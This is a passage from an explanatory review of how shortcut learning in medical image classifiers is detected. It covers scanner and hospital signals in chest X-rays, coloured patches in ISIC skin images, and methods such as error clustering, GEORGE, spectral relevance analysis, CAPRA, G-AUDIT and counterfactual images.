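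Classifiers trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Performance also fell a lot when they were trained on the second dataset and tested on the first, even though the Spanish images came from one region. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in what the labels meant could not fully explain it.

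The researchers used three techniques to find what the classifiers relied on. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, often highlighted the image edges and the letters marking left and right. A second kind of network, trained to make COVID-19 images look like the others and vice versa, changed these edges and letters as well as the lungs. The researchers then edited images by hand. In one pair of images, one with COVID-19 and one without, swapping the letters multiplied the classifier's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the image without it and divided them by about 280 for the image with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

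DeGrave and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they audited hundreds of models, partly because randomness in training can make a retrained copy of a published model differ from the original.

Grouping the errors on the original test set could not have exposed this shortcut, because that set contained no bias-conflicting cases. The classifier did make the missing errors on the Spanish images, but these did not expose every shortcut. Patient position, for example, differed between COVID-19 images and the rest in much the same way in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a classifier can therefore use a shortcut and still do well at a new hospital.

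Researchers can also look for source signals without a diagnostic classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast, separates COVID-19 images from the rest. The networks detected differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method doesn't need any classifier errors, but someone has to choose which differences to test.

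### How many errors come from the other scanner

Suppose most diseased training images came from scanner A, and the classifier misses 5% of diseased patients on scanner A and 30% on scanner B. In the next table, these miss rates stay fixed and only the mix of scanners in the test set changes.

| Diseased images from B, out of 1,000 | Misses on A | Misses on B | Share of misses from B | Overall miss rate |
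|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 60 | 60% | 10% |
| 100 | 45 | 30 | 40% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 49 | 6 | 11% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 5% |

When the test set has 100 diseased images from scanner B, 30 of the 75 misses come from B, so someone reading through the errors would mostly see images from scanner A. When it has none, no misses come from B and the overall result looks better than in any other row, but the classifier would still miss 30% of diseased patients at a hospital that used only scanner B.

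Error clustering can find such a shortcut only if the test set contains enough bias-conflicting cases, the classifier misclassifies them, and they lie close together in the embedding.

Bias-conflicting cases are often scarce because test images usually follow the same distribution as the training images, which *Domino* assumes in its definition of slice discovery. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital contribute both diseased and healthy patients, which would supply the missing cases. Even if every diseased image came from A, false alarms on healthy images from A could still reveal the shortcut.

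A small group can rank too low to be noticed. Under PlaneSpot's ranking (error rate times number of errors), a cluster of 20 diseased images from B would score 0.30 × 6 = 1.8, while a single cluster of the 980 images from A would score 0.05 × 49 = 2.45 and rank above it. Splitting A into several clusters would put B first, so the ranking would depend on the number of clusters.

A shortcut can also change scores without causing errors. If a classifier gives diseased images a score of 0.9 on scanner A and 0.6 on scanner B, it classifies them all correctly at a threshold of 0.5. A method that uses only right and wrong answers would miss this difference, although the Brier score would be worse on B. If a hospital later raised the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the classifier would miss every diseased patient scanned on B.

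Johnson and colleagues say slice discovery aims to find groups that are both coherent and high in error. Images from one scanner or hospital may easily form a coherent group. In the embeddings that Zech and colleagues examined, images varied more by hospital than by pneumonia, and those from Mount Sinai were largely separate from the others. But a cluster of all the images from one scanner may not have a high error rate, because it mixes diseased and healthy patients. If scanner B also supplied 900 healthy images, all classified correctly, its 30 misses would give the cluster an error rate of only 3%. Clustering diseased and healthy images separately, as Olesen and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

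### Noise, squares and the layers of a network

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) studied this with shortcuts of known strength in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a network to detect collapsed lung on about 2,900 CheXpert X-rays, after adding an artificial mark linked to the diagnosis. One mark was faint random noise over the whole image, meant to imitate the effect of a scanner. The others were small squares in a fixed or random place, meant to imitate a hospital tag or a medical device.

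They measured how much more often the network detected the disease when the mark agreed with the diagnosis than when it did not. In their test set, the marks appeared equally often in both classes, so there were many bias-conflicting cases. A test set with the same bias as the training data would contain fewer. The last two columns of the next table are calculated for such a test set. Prevalence there means the share of diseased images that have the noise.

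| Prevalence of the noise in training | Gap in detection rate | Diseased images without the noise, out of 1,000 | Extra misses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45 points | 250 | 111 |
| 85% | 75 points | 150 | 112 |
| 95% | 94 points | 50 | 47 |
| 100% | 100 points | 0 | 0 |

The network relied on the noise most when every diseased training image had it, but an ordinary test set would then show no extra misses. Noise in only 75% or 85% of those images would leave the most errors to group. Some of the gap comes from the noise itself, because even a network trained on clean images showed a 13-point gap when tested with noise. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise hides useful texture in the lungs.

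The researchers attached probes to the network's layers to see where a shortcut appears. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the diagnosis from the output of one layer. They measured confidence as the distance of a probe's score from 0.5. Compared with a network trained on clean images, the network trained with noise became far too confident in its earliest layers, whereas the squares had little effect until later layers. Early layers pick up simple patterns such as texture, while recognising an object takes more processing.

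Most slice discovery methods use the penultimate layer, where the network may already have turned a scanner's texture into general evidence for the disease. Boland and colleagues did not try clustering images by their activations in an early layer, which might separate the scanners more clearly but would also group images by many textures that have no effect on the diagnosis.

To reduce this effect, they trained a second network on a small set of images known to be free of the mark, and trained the main network to imitate it layer by layer. At a prevalence of 95%, this reduced the gap from 91 points to 9 for the fixed square, but only from 94 to 37 for the noise. Such a clean set is difficult to collect when nobody has noticed the scanner signal.

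### Two scanners and four collapsed lungs

Pedersen and colleagues applied the same probes to real images. Without changing the network, they attached 17 probes to the image network of MedCLIP, one of the image-text models that Sourget and colleagues had tested. They trained the probes to detect collapsed lung in NIH-CXR14, and both collapsed lung and enlarged hearts in PadChest, a Spanish collection of images taken on scanners made by Philips and Imaging Dynamics Company (IDC).

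In NIH-CXR14, the final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. As in the study by Sourget and colleagues, this small gap does not rule out heavy reliance on drains, because the researchers seem to have split the healthy images by drain too. The probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of the network and then rose most for patients with a collapse. Among patients without one, it was higher when a drain was present. The researchers think this fits the late appearance of Boland and colleagues' squares. But higher confidence does not show that the drains pushed the scores towards a collapse, because a confidence of 0.4 can mean a score of 0.9 or 0.1.

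The PadChest results allow a more direct check, because the two scanners imaged similar numbers of enlarged hearts but very different numbers of collapsed lungs.

| PadChest test images | Enlarged heart | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased images, Philips | 957 | 78 |
| Diseased images, IDC | 909 | 4 |
| AUROC, Philips | 0.893 | 0.801 |
| AUROC, IDC | 0.917 | 0.852 |
| AUROC, both scanners pooled | 0.905 | 0.875 |
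| AUROC of the scanner alone (calculated) | 0.51 | 0.73 |

For collapsed lung, the pooled AUROC is higher than the AUROC on either scanner, as it was for pneumonia in the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The figures imply that the probe ranked a collapsed lung from Philips above a healthy lung from IDC at least 94% of the time, compared with 80% when both images came from Philips. The probe must therefore have tended to give healthy lungs higher scores on Philips images than on IDC images. For enlarged hearts, where knowing the scanner barely helps predict the diagnosis, the pooled AUROC is between the AUROCs on the two scanners.

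A scanner shortcut would produce this pattern. It would also appear if the hospital X-rayed its sicker patients on the Philips machine and the network reacted to other signs of illness. Comparing the two scanners on patients with similar conditions would help separate these explanations.

Clustering missed diagnoses could hardly have revealed the pattern, because the probe could miss at most four collapsed lungs on the IDC scanner, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images. The AUROC of 0.852 for IDC is also unreliable, and Pedersen and colleagues could not calculate a margin of error for it.

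The probes' confidence for collapsed lung in PadChest jumped at the third block, which resembles the early effect of Boland and colleagues' noise. But IDC images also have a localised mark, the letter "R" in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the curves are not enough to tell whether the model used a noise-like signal or the letter. They also warn that the small number of diseased images can distort the curves, that both collections contain errors (one PadChest image labelled with lung diseases shows a skull), and that they tested only one model.

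### Estimating the scanner or testing the records

If error clustering has too few cases to work with, developers can check the scanner or hospital directly, provided they know it. When the records are missing, they can use CAPRA, the method by which Li and colleagues estimate attributes from the image. It adjusts each estimate with a small set of images whose true values are known:

q(v) = (1 − λ) s(v) + λ C(v̂, v).

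Here s(v) is the network's probability for value v, after a correction for overconfidence, and v̂ is the value with the highest probability. C(v̂, v) is how often the true value is v when the network predicts v̂. Suppose the network gives a 90% probability that an image came from camera A, but only 70% of the known images it assigned to A came from that camera. With λ = 0.5, the adjusted probability is 80%.

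On a collection of Brazilian retinal photographs, most of the benefit of the adjustment came from records for 2% to 5% of the images. CAPRA's groups matched the attribute most closely linked to failure, the patient's age band, for 83% of images, compared with about 37% for groups made without attribute labels. The results were less clear for CheXpert, where the attribute was whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. CAPRA's groups matched it for 70.5% of images, slightly fewer than ordinary image clusters (72.2%), but scored higher on a measure of shared information (0.43 against 0.11). Li and colleagues stress that the estimates are not the true records and that the method still needs testing at more hospitals.

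Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, check the data before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier. Their method, G-AUDIT, asks how much a recorded attribute A reveals about the diagnosis Y, which they call its utility, and how well a network can recover the attribute from the image, which they call its detectability. Both are based on mutual information:

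utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H measures uncertainty. If knowing the scanner makes the diagnosis no easier to guess, the utility is zero. For detectability, they compare the true attribute with a network's prediction of it. When the disease shapes the image, they train separate networks for diseased and healthy images, so that the networks can't predict the attribute simply by recognising the disease.

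| ISIC 2019 skin images | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers took the collection's 25,331 training images, left out those with missing attribute values, and resized the rest to the same dimensions. A network could still recover the original height and width, probably because these depend on the camera or clinic, which leaves other traces in the image. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial mark of similar utility and reversed its link with the diagnosis in the test data. AUROC fell by about 0.2. This drop is a worst case and doesn't show that an ordinary classifier would use image size.

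Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would detect problems such as the chest drains automatically, but it could do so only if the data recorded the drains, and NIH-CXR14 did not. An attribute with low utility can also still predict the disease well. In PadChest, the mutual information between the scanner and collapsed lung is only about 0.003 bits because the disease is so rare, yet the scanner alone would give an AUROC of 0.73. Drenkow and colleagues caution against comparing utility values across datasets.

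| Method | What it must be given | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error clustering | A trained classifier and test images with diagnoses | Shortcuts that cause few or no errors in those images |
| CAPRA | A list of attributes, records of them for a small set of images, and diagnoses | Attributes that nobody listed |
| G-AUDIT | Diagnoses and attribute records for all the images it analyses | Attributes that nobody recorded, and whether a trained classifier uses any of them |

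Even with a perfect estimate of the scanner, neither CAPRA nor error clustering can measure how often a classifier misses the disease on a scanner that supplied no diseased images. G-AUDIT is more useful in this case because a scanner with no diseased patients stands out in the records before training.

### No clear discovery from errors alone

Error clustering alone does not appear to have revealed an unrecorded scanner or hospital shortcut in any published case, although a paper on another subject may report one. Few people have looked, and in 2024 Olesen and colleagues noted that slice discovery was not yet widely used in medical imaging.

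The closest candidate for a scanner or hospital signal found by grouping errors is a set of chest X-rays marked with the letter "R", which d'Eon and colleagues found with Spotlight. Such letters can identify a hospital, but the researchers did not trace these to a source or test whether the classifier used them. The side-view failures that Liu and colleagues planted are even weaker evidence, because the researchers knew what to look for and the metadata recorded the view.

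Researchers could test the idea on the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues by hiding each patient's hospital from a slice discovery method and checking whether its groups separated the hospitals. If they held out a fifth of the patients for testing, the test set would contain about 100 NIH patients with pneumonia when the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, 20 when the rate was nine times higher at Mount Sinai, and 2 in the most extreme set. Running the method on all three test sets would show how many bias-conflicting cases it needs, and whether false alarms at Mount Sinai could make up for the shortage of NIH patients with pneumonia.

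## Coloured patches in skin images found without using errors

A shortcut can be easy to see and still cause few errors. In the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images, about half of the benign lesions appear with a brightly coloured patch that is not part of the lesion. These images are very easy to classify, so classifiers seldom get them wrong. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) used the archive in *No Subclass Left Behind* to test GEORGE, which clusters all the images of a class, whether or not the classifier got them right.

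### Why the errors do not point to the patches

Sohoni and colleagues trained a standard network to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. They then compared different groups of benign images with the same malignant images.

| Benign images in the comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.957 |
| With a patch (calculated) | 0.99 |
| Without a patch | 0.922 |
| Without a patch, no biopsy (calculated) | 0.97 |
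| Without a patch, biopsied | 0.875 |

The calculated figures come from the formula used for chest drains, but with the benign images divided into subgroups. The paper gives 48% as the share with a patch in one place and as the share without a patch in another, but the result is about 0.99 either way.

Suppose the classifier raises a false alarm on 1% of benign lesions with a patch and 15% of those without. In a test set with 500 of each, it would raise 5 false alarms on lesions with a patch and 75 on those without. Someone looking through these 80 images would see mostly ordinary pictures of skin and, as with the chest drains, would have to notice that the patch was missing from most of them.

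A classifier may not even produce false alarms. Malignant images are much rarer than benign ones, and Sohoni and colleagues report that standard classifiers got 100% of the benign images right and did much worse on the malignant ones. Every error is then a missed cancer, and if no malignant image has a patch, none of the errors is a bias-conflicting case.

It would help to look at the best results as well as the worst, as Olesen and colleagues did when they found the ECG cables. The best cluster of benign lesions would probably be full of patches, but a method that returns only the worst clusters would miss it.

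### Clustering every image in a class

GEORGE takes each image's embedding from the classifier's penultimate layer and shortens it with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring images close together. It then fits Gaussian mixture models to the benign and malignant images separately, trying between 2 and 10 clusters. To choose the number, it uses the silhouette score, which for one image is

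silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here a is the image's average distance to the other images in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 8, the score is 0.75. A score near zero means the image lies between two clusters.

Sohoni and colleagues found that ordinary clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. So GEORGE also splits each cluster into five and keeps a piece as a new cluster if its silhouette score improves and it isn't too small.

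GEORGE grouped the skin images using only their UMAP coordinates, so it did not use the classifier's errors directly. On some other datasets, it grouped images by how far they lay towards the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary, which Sohoni and colleagues admit is close to just picking out the mistakes.

The researchers trained the classifier and clustered the images ten times. Images with and without a patch fell into different clusters over 99% of the time. GEORGE often divided the images without a patch into several clusters, but these together held more than 97% of them and almost nothing else. Clustering embeddings from a general-purpose image network was worse at identifying the groups with poor results, which suggests that training on the diagnosis had made the patches stand out.

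Sohoni and colleagues already had labels for the patches, but the method also found a group they had not labelled. In seven of the ten runs, at least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster, according to the archive's record of how doctors had reached each diagnosis. This group does not point to a shortcut. Doctors usually biopsy a lesion because it looks suspicious, so these benign lesions are hard for people to classify too.

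The clusters also don't prove that the classifier relied on the patches. Every benign image with a patch came from SONIC, a study of moles in children. The classifier might have recognised children's skin or the study's cameras instead, or the moles might have looked harmless. The patch images often split further by patch colour, which probably matters little to the diagnosis. Grouping images without using errors doesn't separate differences that affect performance from those that don't, so someone has to measure the classifier's performance on each cluster afterwards.

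### Retraining for the worst cluster

GEORGE's second step trains a new classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster. For the skin images, it minimises

max over c of (1 / (n_c + m)) Σᵢ lossᵢ,

where n_c is the number of images in benign cluster c, m is the number of malignant images, and the sum covers both. Doing well on a large, easy cluster therefore can't make up for doing badly on a small, hard one.

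This step did not help. AUROC was 0.912 on images without a patch, slightly below the original 0.922, and almost unchanged on biopsied lesions, at 0.876. The overall AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.927. By the same calculation as before, AUROC on images with a patch must have dropped from about 0.99 to 0.94, which accounts for most of the overall loss.

A classifier that had stopped relying on patches would show such a drop, and its lower overall score would then better reflect its diagnostic ability. But retraining might instead have made the classifier worse at recognising children's moles. We can't tell from the AUROCs which explanation is right.

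Retraining with the true patch labels gave similar results, so imperfect clusters were not the main problem. Even with those labels, the classifier's training loss on images without a patch hardly fell. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently harder to classify, or that the network lacked the capacity to do better.

They see a use for the clusters even without retraining. They warn that if developers set one threshold from the overall results, the classifier will miss more cancers among the difficult lesions than intended. Their figures imply more false alarms in the biopsied group than the overall AUROC suggests, but do not directly measure missed cancers, because that group contains only benign lesions.

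### Grouping images by what drove the prediction

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, which clusters explanations of the predictions instead of embeddings. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

The analysis starts with a heatmap, or saliency map, for each image. One way to make it is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's score backwards through the network until every pixel has a share of it. If zⱼₖ is what unit j contributed to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, then

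Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) Rₖ.

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, its relevance is divided between them in the same proportion, as 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

The next step links each heatmap to its most similar neighbours, then gives each image a few coordinates that place strongly linked images close together. A standard algorithm clusters these coordinates, and a person looks at the images and heatmaps in each cluster. In recordings of video games, this method separated phases of play that were less clear when the researchers analysed the frames instead of the heatmaps.

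If a classifier relied on the coloured patches, its heatmaps would highlight the patch in images that had one and the lesion or skin in the others. Images with and without patches could therefore form separate clusters even if every prediction were correct.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, adapted the method to large collections and applied it to everyday photographs, faces and the ISIC 2019 skin images. They added a score for how clearly the clusters in a class separate, so that people could look at the most suspicious classes first. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they checked by eye the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 others. A high score was a good sign of a possible shortcut, but some of the lowest-scoring classes had one too.

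They also give a reason to look beyond embeddings. In one experiment they added a small grey square to a quarter of the training pictures of aeroplanes. An algorithm that looks for outliers in the network's embeddings was hardly better than chance at finding the altered pictures. When they instead put the square on pictures of other things and relabelled those as aeroplanes, the algorithm found them perfectly. A square beside a real aeroplane doesn't make the picture unusual for its class. But the experiment did not establish that the network had learned to use the square. Searching for outliers also differs from clustering, and GEORGE easily separated the skin patches by their embeddings.

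People still have to judge whether a cluster shows a shortcut. Of the 32 clusters for swimming trunks, the two that stood out most contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed bare male torsos, which Anders and colleagues counted as a shortcut. For a skin classifier, a dermatologist would have to judge the clusters, because heatmaps that highlight the edge of a lesion might reflect either a sign of cancer or a habit of the photographer.

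### Two errors and a thousand heatmaps

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested spectral relevance analysis on medical images in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Their results allow a rough comparison between examining a classifier's errors and clustering its heatmaps, although they mainly aimed to compare ways of correcting classifiers and did not run a slice discovery method alongside spectral relevance analysis.

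They trained a network to detect breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals, one with pinker images and the other with more purple ones. In the training and validation images, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network got all 800 training images right and 99% of the 200 validation images. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, its accuracy was only 55.3%.

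The validation set thus contained two errors. The published accuracies imply that both came from the same combination of hospital and diagnosis, and that the colour pointed to the wrong label in both. Someone who examined the two images carefully might have suspected a problem, but two images are too few to cluster.

Spectral relevance analysis used heatmaps for all 1,000 training and validation images. It worked well on the 500 cancer images, where it led the researchers to a group of 11 that included 8 of the 10 images from the less common hospital. It failed on the healthy images. A few of them had a black bar across part of the picture, and the clusters followed the bar instead of the colour. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it may also have been a shortcut, but Delzer and Bender did not test it.

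A heatmap suits an object that occupies its own part of the image, such as a patch. Colour and scanner noise cover the same pixels as the tissue, so a pixel-level heatmap can't easily show which of them the classifier used. Heatmaps from deeper layers can help, and Delzer and Bender usually got their best results on medical images from the last layers. But a fixed position in the image wasn't enough to make a feature easy to find. They added a watermark to photographs of faces and made it bolder in most pictures of people smiling. Of the 30 images of unsmiling people that the analysis picked out as having a bold watermark, only 6 had one. The ISIC patches should be easier, because a patch is either there or not, whereas every face had a watermark of some strength.

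The analysis also depended heavily on the researchers' judgement. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they drew most of the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps, after trying many settings. They knew which feature they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups.

### Adding or removing the patch

As with the ECG cables, the direct test of a suspected feature is to change it and run the classifier again. Anders and colleagues measure a classifier's sensitivity as the average change in its output:

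S = (1/n) Σᵢ |f(h(xᵢ)) − f(xᵢ)|.

Here f(xᵢ) is the score for an image without the feature, and h adds the feature. Suppose three malignant lesions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and pasting a coloured patch beside them lowers the scores to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The average change is 0.27, and at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier now misses two of the three cancers.

The test creates the bias-conflicting images that the archive may lack. It could also separate the effect of the patch from that of other features of the SONIC images. If the classifier relied on children's skin or a particular camera instead, pasting patches onto other images would barely change its predictions.

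Adding a patch is easier than removing one, because removing it requires inventing the skin underneath. A pasted patch can still leave an unnatural edge, so researchers should also paste in, as a control, a piece of plain skin of the same size.

According to Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, Winkler and colleagues have already shown that a different kind of mark, skin markings added to images of lesions, could reverse a network's decision.

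The test can also show that a suspected shortcut has little effect. Among the ImageNet pictures of garbage trucks that Anders and colleagues studied, one cluster had heatmaps that highlighted a watermark. Adding that watermark to every validation image, whatever its class, barely affected accuracy, while adding the pattern of a jigsaw puzzle made accuracy collapse. The heatmaps showed which parts of particular pictures contributed to the network's predictions, but not whether the same features were strong enough to cause errors in other pictures.

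Like Nam and colleagues, Anders and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, each time colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. All the networks were about 99% accurate on test digits coloured the same way. When the researchers coloured every test digit, some networks did only slightly worse, while others fell to 10%, which is chance for ten digits. The heatmap clusters separated clearly in the networks for six of the ten digits. One of these six networks was not easily misled by colour, and a network that was often misled showed no separation.

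### Generated images judged by experts

Pasting in a patch requires someone to suspect the patch first. With counterfactual images, an expert can find candidate features as well as test them. A generative network changes an image just enough to reverse the classifier's prediction, and the expert judges whether the change should have altered the diagnosis.

With Delzer and Bender's smile classifier, the generator sometimes turned a prediction of "not smiling" into "smiling" by changing the mouth, which is a valid reason, and sometimes only by making the watermark bolder. With skin images, the generator might turn a malignant prediction into a benign one by adding a coloured patch. A dermatologist would say that the lesion still looked malignant, and the disagreement would expose the shortcut. If the generator instead changed the lesion's pigment pattern and the dermatologist agreed with the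 new diagnosis, the classifier would be using a real sign.

The share of generated images to which the expert and the classifier give the same label roughly measures how much the classifier relies on sound features. If 40 of 100 images change the lesion convincingly and 60 only add a patch, the share is 40%.

The images on which they disagree can also serve as new training data, with their original diagnosis as the label. Delzer and Bender tried this on 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The classifier should have judged a follicle's stage of growth by its layers of cells, but larger follicles were usually at a later stage. Retraining raised accuracy from 48% to 67% on the combination of size and stage it classified worst. On the tissue images described above, average accuracy across the four combinations rose from 55% to 79%. It did not improve in a second version of that experiment,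 in which the healthy tissue came equally from both hospitals.

These experiments used a network trained on balanced data in place of the expert, so the results do not show how well physicians would do. The network always returned a diagnosis, whereas a dermatologist might find a generated image unconvincing or impossible to judge. Han and colleagues did use a radiologist, but several things may have changed at once in their generated X-rays.

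Generated skin images could have the same problem, although the generator that Delzer and Bender used is meant to make only one change to each image. If a generator added a patch and also lightened the lesion, a dermatologist might accept the benign diagnosis because of the lighter lesion and overlook the patch. Researchers could make two other versions of the image, one with only the patch and one with only the lighter lesion, and check which of them reversed the prediction.
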